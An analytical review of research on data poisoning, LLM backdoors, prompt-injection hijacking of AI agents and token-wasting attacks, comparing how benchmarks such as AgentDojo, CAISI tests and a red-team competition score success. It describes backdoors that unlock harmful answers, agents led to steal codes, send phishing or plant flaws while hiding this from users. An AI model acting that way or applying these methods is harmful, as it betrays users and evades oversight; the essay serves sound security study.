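In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue that indiscriminate attacks are harder than targeted ones because they must change the model's predictions on a large share of inputs, which requires substantial changes to the model. An attacker who wants one wrong prediction can leave the rest of the model almost unchanged. Koh et al. mention an earlier attack that used about 50 poisoned examples to cause an error on a single test input.

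For a single picture, causing any error is never harder than causing a chosen one. Poisoning changes the order of difficulty because targeted and untargeted poisoning differ in how many inputs they have to affect. When an attacker alters inputs to a finished model, errors on 10,000 pictures are 10,000 separate tasks, and causing one error doesn't make another harder to cause. An untargeted poisoner has to cause all 10,000 errors with one model, while training on the clean examples pushes that model toward the correct answers.

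Indiscriminate attacks can still do a lot of damage to simple models. Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an input, by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data. This raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks worked even though the defender first discarded the 5% of examples in each class that looked most unusual.

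Two of the three methods start by choosing a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with. The attacker finds this model by training on the clean data plus test examples with their labels reversed, then looks for poisoned examples that would lead ordinary training to similar weights. The faster method raised the spam filter's error to 17% in 27 seconds. An older approach, which improves the poisoned examples step by step, took 286 minutes.

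The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The 24% error rate combines spam that gets through with legitimate mail that the filter blocks, so it doesn't show whether a spammer or a saboteur would benefit more.

### Lowering the accuracy of neural networks

Neural networks have been much harder to degrade. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained a separate network to generate all the poisoned pictures at once. Their method estimates how changing the poisoned pictures would alter the victim network's weights after training. They compared it with older attacks, again adding poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the training set.

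| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poisoning | Drop from wrong labels alone | Drop from the attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression (a linear model) | 92.35% | 1.52 points | 2.79 points |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 points | 1.50 points |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 points | 1.11 points |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 points | 4.29 points |
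| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 points | 5.54 points |

The attack raised ResNet-18's error rate from about 5% to 11%. That could matter a great deal to some users, but the model still classified 89% of the pictures correctly. If an availability violation means that a system becomes useless, none of these attacks achieved one.

Wrong labels alone had almost no effect on the neural networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled pictures as there were clean ones, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. Their own attack also lowered accuracy by much less than the share of poisoned data when that share was large.

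Lu and colleagues also used MetaPoison, a method designed for sample-specific attacks, to try to lower overall accuracy. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by only 2.05 points. A method that is good at causing one chosen error may therefore be ineffective at causing many errors.

Some indiscriminate attacks on deep networks alter most or all of the training set. Some researchers propose these attacks as a way for people to make the pictures they publish useless for training. Lu and colleagues consider such attacks less realistic for an attacker who can only add data. Cinà and colleagues also call control of so many examples a very demanding assumption, and say it is unclear whether indiscriminate attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice.

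### Changing one prediction

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured sample-specific attacks on the same kind of network and dataset, ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They used "targeted" in the older sense but also required a particular wrong label. Their main method, gradient matching, slightly alters training images so that training on them pushes the weights toward the chosen error.

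Xu and colleagues let the attacker replace 1% of the training pictures with altered ones that kept their correct labels. For 100 pictures of planes, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels and repeated every attack on eight networks. On average, the plane received the chosen label in 78.94% of trials.

With 3% poison, the indiscriminate attack on ResNet-18 raised the chance of an error on an average test picture by 5.54 percentage points. With 1% poison, the sample-specific attack caused a picture selected in advance to get a particular wrong label about 79% of the time. The two studies trained their networks differently, and all the selected pictures showed planes. Still, the gap is large enough to support the argument of Koh and colleagues, especially since the sample-specific attacker had less poison and needed a particular label.

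A sample-specific attack also barely changes the usual scores. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so one new error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. An owner who checks only overall accuracy would notice the saboteur's attack long before the attack on a single employee.

### How success depends on the victim and the label

Attack success varied widely around the 79% average. Xu and colleagues found that 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. To explain this, they trained many networks on clean data and recorded how often each test picture received its correct label during training. For pictures of planes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 that networks classified least reliably and 47.28% of the time on the 50 they classified most reliably.

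The difference between easy and hard pictures was clearest when the attacker had little poison. The table shows the success rates for pictures of dogs.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | Dogs that networks classify reliably | Dogs that networks often misclassify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

With 0.1% of the training pictures poisoned (about 50), the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the hard cases and two-thirds of the easy ones.

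Some of the easy cases may have needed no attack. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of picture and target label because a clean model already gave the picture that wrong label. If the averages for unreliable pictures include such pairs, they overstate the poison's effect.

The success rate also depended on which wrong label the attacker chose, as it does in attacks on finished models. For ships, it averaged 67% with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest, while for cats it averaged 92% and 99%.

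The reliability measure separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it explained about 2% of the variation. It didn't consistently predict success on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues think the networks trained on it had too few pictures per class to learn well.

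Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest pictures, which they call the worst case. This is a sensible test of a new attack method, but for a model's owner the worst case is the picture that is easiest to poison. An attacker with a grudge against one employee has to use her photograph, however difficult it is, while an attacker who would accept any employee can choose an easy one.

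All these attackers knew the network's design and how its owner would train it. Xu and colleagues took their attacks from a 2021 benchmark by Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues, and they cite its finding that attacks succeed much less often when the attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute model. The order of difficulty is therefore best supported for attackers who know the network's design and training in detail.

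Backdoor attacks usually require less knowledge than the other two kinds of poisoning. Koh and colleagues point out that two early backdoor attacks worked without knowledge of the victim's model, and that one of them didn't need the training data either. But a backdoor attacker also has to put the trigger into the input later, which the other two kinds don't require.

### Which goals the poisoning papers chose

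*Wild Patterns Reloaded* classifies about 45 attacks on image models by goal. The following count includes each paper once per goal, so one paper, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, is counted twice.

| Goal | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 16 | 36% |
| Sample-specific | 10 | 22% |
| Backdoor | 19 | 42% |

Nearly two-thirds of the attacks affect only chosen inputs or inputs with a trigger. The backdoors, and most of the sample-specific attacks, also aim for a label the attacker chose. The complaint that research measured "any error" therefore doesn't fit this literature well. As with the earlier catalogues, though, the count doesn't show how often other researchers used these methods. It also covers only image models up to 2022.

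The indiscriminate attacks came first, and most of them target small models such as linear classifiers. Only four of the 16 were designed for deep networks, and two of those assume that the attacker can alter a large part of the training set. Difficulty may therefore have influenced which goals researchers chose, since those who moved to deep networks found backdoors and single errors easier to achieve.

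The setting also rules out some attacker goals. If a company pays someone else to train its model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor but can't visibly lower the model's accuracy, because the model would fail the company's checks. The trainer could still make the model slow instead of inaccurate, as one attack in the survey does.

The few real cases that Cinà and colleagues mention also involve fairly specific outputs. Besides the abuse taught to Tay and to later chatbots in China and South Korea, they describe extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would return them for that phrase. The attack affected only that search, and a general fall in the quality of image search would not have served the extremists' purpose.

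### A backdoor chosen because it was easy to measure

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published poisoning experiment on language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

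Researchers wanted to know whether larger models are harder to poison. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models for each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

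Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. After training, the researchers gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable, as random tokens are. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

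The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The models also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

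Indiscriminate attacks may scale differently from backdoors as datasets grow. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on image classifiers did less damage when the training set was larger, with poison held at 3% of the data. A backdoor in a language model needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples as the dataset grew, while these attacks on overall accuracy needed more than a constant share of the data to do the same damage. The models and tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a backdoor adds one new behavior and leaves the rest unchanged.

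Souly and colleagues say they chose gibberish "because it can be measured during pretraining", the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. A backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses would be more worrying. But a model that has only been pretrained doesn't refuse anything, so it may continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. The difference appears only after safety training, so to measure it the researchers would have had to finish pretraining every model and then train each one further.

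The perplexity score counts any sufficiently improbable text as a success, so it resembles an untargeted score in that the attacker doesn't need a particular output. However, a fluent but false answer would hardly raise perplexity, although many attackers would find it more useful than random tokens. The score therefore measures only a breakdown that is easy to detect, rather than all errors or one chosen error.

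### Neither availability nor integrity

Souly and colleagues call the gibberish attack a denial of service, but the backdoored model works normally for anyone whose prompts don't contain the trigger. If only the attacker knows the phrase and types it in, no other user receives gibberish, so the attack doesn't violate availability.

The label "integrity violation" doesn't fit well either. An integrity violation makes the system accept something harmful, such as a stranger's face or a fraudulent payment, which gibberish doesn't do. The system does otherwise work normally, as the definition also requires, and the survey by Cinà and colleagues puts all backdoors in this category.

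Whether the attack is targeted depends on whose prompts contain the trigger. If a saboteur hides the trigger phrase on a competitor's web page, anyone who asks the model to summarise that page would receive nonsense. This would be an availability attack on that page, much like an attack that makes a spam filter block one expected message.

A trigger can also be something that people write without knowing it is a trigger. Souly and colleagues mention backdoors that respond to a writing style shared by one social group. If such a backdoor made the model produce gibberish, the model would be unusable for that group but still work for everyone else. They used a fixed phrase as the trigger, so their experiment doesn't show how many poisoned documents this attack would take.

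### Evidence about more specific goals

Souly and colleagues also tested two more specific behaviours, but in different models or at other stages of training.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Model and stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Four sizes, pretraining from scratch | 250 documents sufficed at every size |
| Switching from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, pretraining resumed halfway | Success depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share |
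| Switching from English to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | Over 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | The number of poisoned samples mattered much more than the amount of clean data |

Making a model switch languages is a more demanding goal than making it produce gibberish, because the model must still write coherent text in a specific language. The researchers chose this goal partly because it is also easy to score during pretraining. The result supports the claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, even when the output has to be coherent.

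It doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough. In one test with Pythia, the attack worked well after four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, about 4,100 in total. Packing so many poisoned samples into each batch made each one less effective, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 250.

The experiments on harmful requests come closest to what a real attacker might want. The researchers fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Some examples showed a harmful answer to a harmful question containing the trigger, and an equal number showed a refusal to answer a harmful question without it. One Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. The model refused 93% of the time when the prompt instead contained a phrase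 similar to the trigger.

Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. However, these models could already write harmful answers and only had to learn from the poisoned samples when to stop refusing. The result is good evidence about poisoned fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show how many web documents an attacker would need to plant the same behaviour during pretraining.

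All three behaviours are also broad, since any gibberish, any German text or any harmful answer counts as a success. An attacker might instead want a model to recommend one product, repeat one false claim or insert one security flaw into a program. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

The attacker's goal may also affect whether a backdoor survives later training. Souly and colleagues report that in a 2024 pretraining study, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data with several goals. The gibberish backdoors survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but most of those meant to unlock harmful answers did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, however, planted backdoors after pretraining and found in 2024 that those for writing insecure code or declaring hatred could survive safety training, especially in larger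 models.

Souly and colleagues found that the Llama backdoor for harmful requests almost disappeared after further fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples. For the language switch, they simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this trained the models directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not do. The researchers did not train their gibberish models further, so the figure of 250 documents applies to models straight after pretraining, before a developer would normally release them as assistants.

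## Tests of language models and AI agents

A classifier is wrong whenever its label differs from the correct one, but many summaries of an inbox could serve a user equally well. Testers of language models therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Most security tests of these models look for a particular bad outcome, such as sending a password to the attacker, so the complaint that research measured "any error" mostly does not apply to them. They are weaker at measuring attacks meant only to make the system fail, or become too slow or expensive to run.

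### What counts as a wrong output

The problem is harder when the model is an agent, which can act through tools such as an email account or a payment system. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent might pay the wrong amount, stop to ask an unnecessary question, or pay the bill but also forward the bank statement to a stranger. The untargeted condition from the image tests, f(x′) ≠ y, needs a correct output y, but nobody can write down y for this task as one exact series of words and actions. A tester can only check chosen features of the result, such as whether the right company received the right sum and whether any money went elsewhere.

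In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material together as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Attempts to make a model break its developer's safety rules have a different goal, and the attacker is usually the user rather than someone trying to harm the user.

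### AgentDojo's three scores

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated workplaces, where they handle office files and email, Slack messages, travel bookings or a bank account. Each of the 629 test cases combines one of 97 user tasks with one of 27 attacker tasks from the same workplace. In one case, the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day, while a planted message tells the agent to send a security code to the attacker.

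After each run, a program inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without any attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
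- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

They sometimes subtract utility under attack from 100% and call the result the untargeted attack success rate.

Suppose a tester attacks an agent in 100 runs. The agent completes the user's task safely in 60, carries out the attacker's action in 15, and fails some other way in 25. The targeted success rate is 15%, because the other 25 failures don't help a thief who wants the security code.

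An attacker who wants to keep the user's task from being completed succeeds in the 25 failures and in any of the 15 hijacked runs where the agent also left that task unfinished. This attacker's success rate is therefore between 25% and 40%. AgentDojo's untargeted rate is 40% because it counts every run in which the agent was hijacked or left the user's task unfinished.

The user gets a good result in 60% of the runs under attack, but needs benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, to judge how much harm the attack did. If benign utility is 80%, the attack lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and did not cause all 40 bad runs. The user may also mind the 15 hijacked runs far more than the other 25, and a single percentage can't show that difference.

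The results for four of the ten models in the original study show how far the scores can diverge.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models are about equally useful under attack, but targeted attacks succeed four times as often against GPT-4o as against Claude 3 Opus. Command-R+ looks the safest against targeted attacks. Its untargeted attack success rate is 75%, but it would have failed almost all of those tasks without an attack. Image benchmarks often exclude such failures by counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

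Command-R+ may also have a low targeted rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail at this task even when they attempt it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request.

Some of GPT-4o's runs probably count towards both of its last two scores, because a program that checks the user's task can overlook an extra email to the attacker. The two scores add up to 98%. Without this overlap, only 2% of runs would have failed some other way, but GPT-4o failed 31% of the tasks even without an attack.

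Debenedetti and colleagues also tried attacks meant only to make the agent stop, such as a plain request to stop, swear words, or a warning that the text contained illegal material. The attack that gave the agent another task disrupted the user's work at least as well, although the attacks meant to stop the agent were simple and unoptimised.

### Defences that help against one attacker

Two defences in the original study gave attackers similarly low success rates against GPT-4o but had opposite effects on utility under attack. One uses a separate model to look for planted instructions and aborts the run if it finds any. It reduced targeted success to about 8%, but also reduced utility under attack from 50% to 21%. The other makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside material. It reduced targeted success to 7.5% and raised utility under attack to 56%.

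The detector may even help a saboteur, who only has to plant text that triggers it. Choosing tools in advance works well if the user's task only requires reading and the attacker's requires sending something, but in 17% of the test cases the same tools are enough for both. It also can't stop a hotel owner from planting an instruction that makes the agent recommend that hotel, because the agent needs no extra tool to do so.

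Newer models show the same conflict between security and utility. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the agent's utility without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

An attack success rate of zero can also result from an agent doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions that the user hadn't fully specified. For the main tests, the researchers told the model it had enough information to act. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), extra training lowered the attack success rate against a small Llama model on the easiest AgentDojo tasks from 4.2% to zero. The model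 still completed only 28% of the users' tasks under attack, slightly more than before the training.

### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo and added its own attacker tasks, such as running a program from an unknown website or sending the user's files to a stranger.

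The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the office workplace. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model and tested them on user tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The attacker's goals were equally specific in both tests, so the rise came from better attacks. Longer searches had lowered the scores of image defences in a similar way.

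CAISI also looked at five attacker tasks separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's security code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. The rate was low for large-scale data theft but high for the malicious program, which is alarming because an attacker who can run programs can do almost anything else. If the rate fell by 20 points for the harmless email and rose by 20 points for the ransom, the average would still be 57%, but the danger would be considerably greater.

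Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 attempts. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, so the average combines attacks that nearly always work eventually with attacks that hardly ever do. For a thief who can send the same email many times, the relevant figure is the success rate after repeated attempts on the particular task.

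Later CAISI evaluations kept to specific outcomes. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents using the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the best US model sent none. The phishing comparison is easier to interpret because it concerns a single kind of harm.

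In a 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, attacker task and place where the attacker could hide instructions. It chose the attacks using one set of cases and measured their success on another. This method tests each attacker fairly, but the headline success rate combines four attacker tasks.

### What the figures from 2026 count

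The largest recent test was a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

Participants had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In others, a coding agent plants a security flaw in a program. Both kinds of attack count equally in the overall rate.

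Success rates are lower when the attack must also hide the harmful action. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its answer also met the required conditions, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. That rate may matter to a thief who needs time to escape, but the 16% is more relevant to users, who lose their money whether or not the theft is hidden.

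The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted ones. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24, so its 0.5% average does not show that persistent attackers would eventually succeed in every scenario.

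Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on others. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In the early image experiments, attacks built on a single substitute model rarely made another model give the attacker's chosen label. A chosen action may transfer more easily because the attacker can state it in plain language, which every capable model understands.

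These figures are hard to apply to ordinary use because participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they may get more than the single turn the competition allowed.

Developers have begun to cite the same competition in reports published with new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four harms that its scenarios cover: theft of private data, destruction of data, takeover of a system and unintended payments. Destroying data makes it unavailable, so such a test can include a saboteur, but only one who wants to carry out a specific act.

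| Test | Result | What counts as success | Does it average over unequal harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o | 47.7% | The attacker's assigned task | Yes, from booking an expensive hotel to stealing a security code |
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | The attacker's assigned task | Yes, over five tasks |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1, as Daily Security Review reports it | 48% | Sending phishing emails | No |
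| *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard | 8.2% | The attacker's assigned task | Yes, over several workplaces |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% | A named action, usually hidden from the user | Yes, over up to 37 scenarios |

Every figure in the table measures a targeted goal. Image benchmarks mostly use an untargeted score that counts any error. In tests of language models and agents, that score appears mainly as the complement of utility under attack, which also counts the agent's ordinary mistakes.

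### Attacks that cost time and energy

An attacker can also make a model use much more computation without changing its answer. Researchers long ignored such attacks on trained models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a survey of attacks on an older type of classifier, that availability attacks after training "are not currently considered to be of interest".

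In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work. A language model has to process every token, and it needs more tokens for unusual words than for common ones. The 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" become four tokens, a version with one typing error becomes seven, and a string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16. An unusual input can also lead the model to write a longer output.

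Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a model use more energy and respond more slowly. One method of finding them needs no knowledge of the model. It starts with random inputs, measures how long the system takes to answer each one, keeps the slowest and combines them into new candidates. Sponge examples often increased the energy use and delay of language models by a factor of about 30. A text of 50 characters increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds. Image models slowed down much less.

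Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, gave attackers more work to waste. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted puzzles in web pages and documents that such a model consults. If R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes for question q with material z, the attacker looks for altered material z′ that

maximises R(q, z′) while the answer stays about the same.

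Unlike the gibberish from a poisoned model, the answer looks normal to the user, who often pays a flat fee and never sees the reasoning. The company that runs the application pays for the extra tokens. Three models wrote about 21,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku, but only about 9,000 for harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small steps that a model can check make it reason for longer.

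An attacker can also make an agent waste tokens over many turns. Developers usually limit how many tokens a model may write in one turn, but the total can still grow with the number of turns. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that a tool returns so that the agent had to call the tool repeatedly, with a long list each time, before it received the real result. *SkillBloat* (2026) describes a similar attack through skills, which are shared instruction files for coding agents. Across four combinations of agent and model, its best attacks multiplied token use by 5 to 10 on average, and by 76 in the worst single case.

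| Attack and system | Normal | Under attack | Increase | Effect on the user's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, o1, simple factual questions | 160 reasoning tokens | 7,440 | 46 times | 100% correct in both cases |
| Kumar and colleagues, o1, murder mysteries | 1,300 reasoning tokens | 7,710 | 6 times | 74% correct before, 72% after |
| Kumar and colleagues, OpenCode coding agent | 722 reasoning tokens | 9,175 | 13 times | All programs passed their tests |
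| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 260 output tokens | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% solved before, 96.2% after |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral Large | 87 output tokens | 57,255 | 658 times | Not given for this model |
| *SkillBloat*, Codex with GPT-5.5, one simple task | $0.21 | $5.41 | 26 times | Not given for this task |

The multiple by which an attack increases token use is a poor guide to the damage. In all five tests by Kumar and colleagues, the o1 model wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack, but the increase ranged from 6 to 46 times because some questions needed little reasoning without the attack. Mistral Large has the highest multiple in the table, although the attack on Llama used more tokens. To estimate its possible losses, a company needs the absolute number of tokens per request and their price.

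On the murder mysteries, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%. Differences of a few points mean little in such small tests, but a 14-point drop suggests that an attack meant to raise costs can sometimes cause errors too.

Newer models were no better protected. Under the same attack, OpenAI's older o3-mini wrote about 2,200 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 about 3,600. The older Claude 3.7 wrote 1,700, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote 3,900. Coding agents differed more. A poisoned skill file raised reasoning to 2.8 times the normal amount in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and almost 13 times in OpenCode.

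### Why the usual scores don't register cost

None of the hijacking tests described above measures token use, energy use or delay. If each of the 60 safe and successful runs in the earlier example had used 300 times the normal computing resources, all three AgentDojo scores would be the same. The competition and the CAISI tests score harmful actions, so they miss attacks that only make an agent reason for too long. NIST's taxonomy now includes attacks on energy and delay, but researchers still measure them mostly in separate studies, using datasets that others built to test ability.

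Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximising the expected cost while the agent still solves the user's task with at least a set probability. High utility under attack is therefore no evidence against such an attack. *Clawdrain* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing studies of cost rarely separate the resources an agent uses from whether it finishes the task and answers correctly.

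Adding a score for token use to AgentDojo would be fairly easy. A tester could record the tokens used in every run and report the share of runs that exceed a fixed budget, which would have to be set for each task because some legitimate requests need a lot of work. Testers would also have to keep measuring utility, because simple defences can make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise have completed with too many tokens. In *SkillBloat*, limits on output length reduced the waste but sometimes stopped the agent from finishing. When Kumar and colleagues had another model filter the planted puzzles out of the documents, one version of their attack no longer increased the amount of reasoning, but accuracy fell by about half because the filter also removed useful information.

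Checking each tool separately may not reveal an attack. The attack in *OverServe* (2026) pairs ordinary prompts with tools that report the true status of a service and never tell the agent to call them again. A reviewer could approve each part, and the agent would still make far more calls than the task needs.
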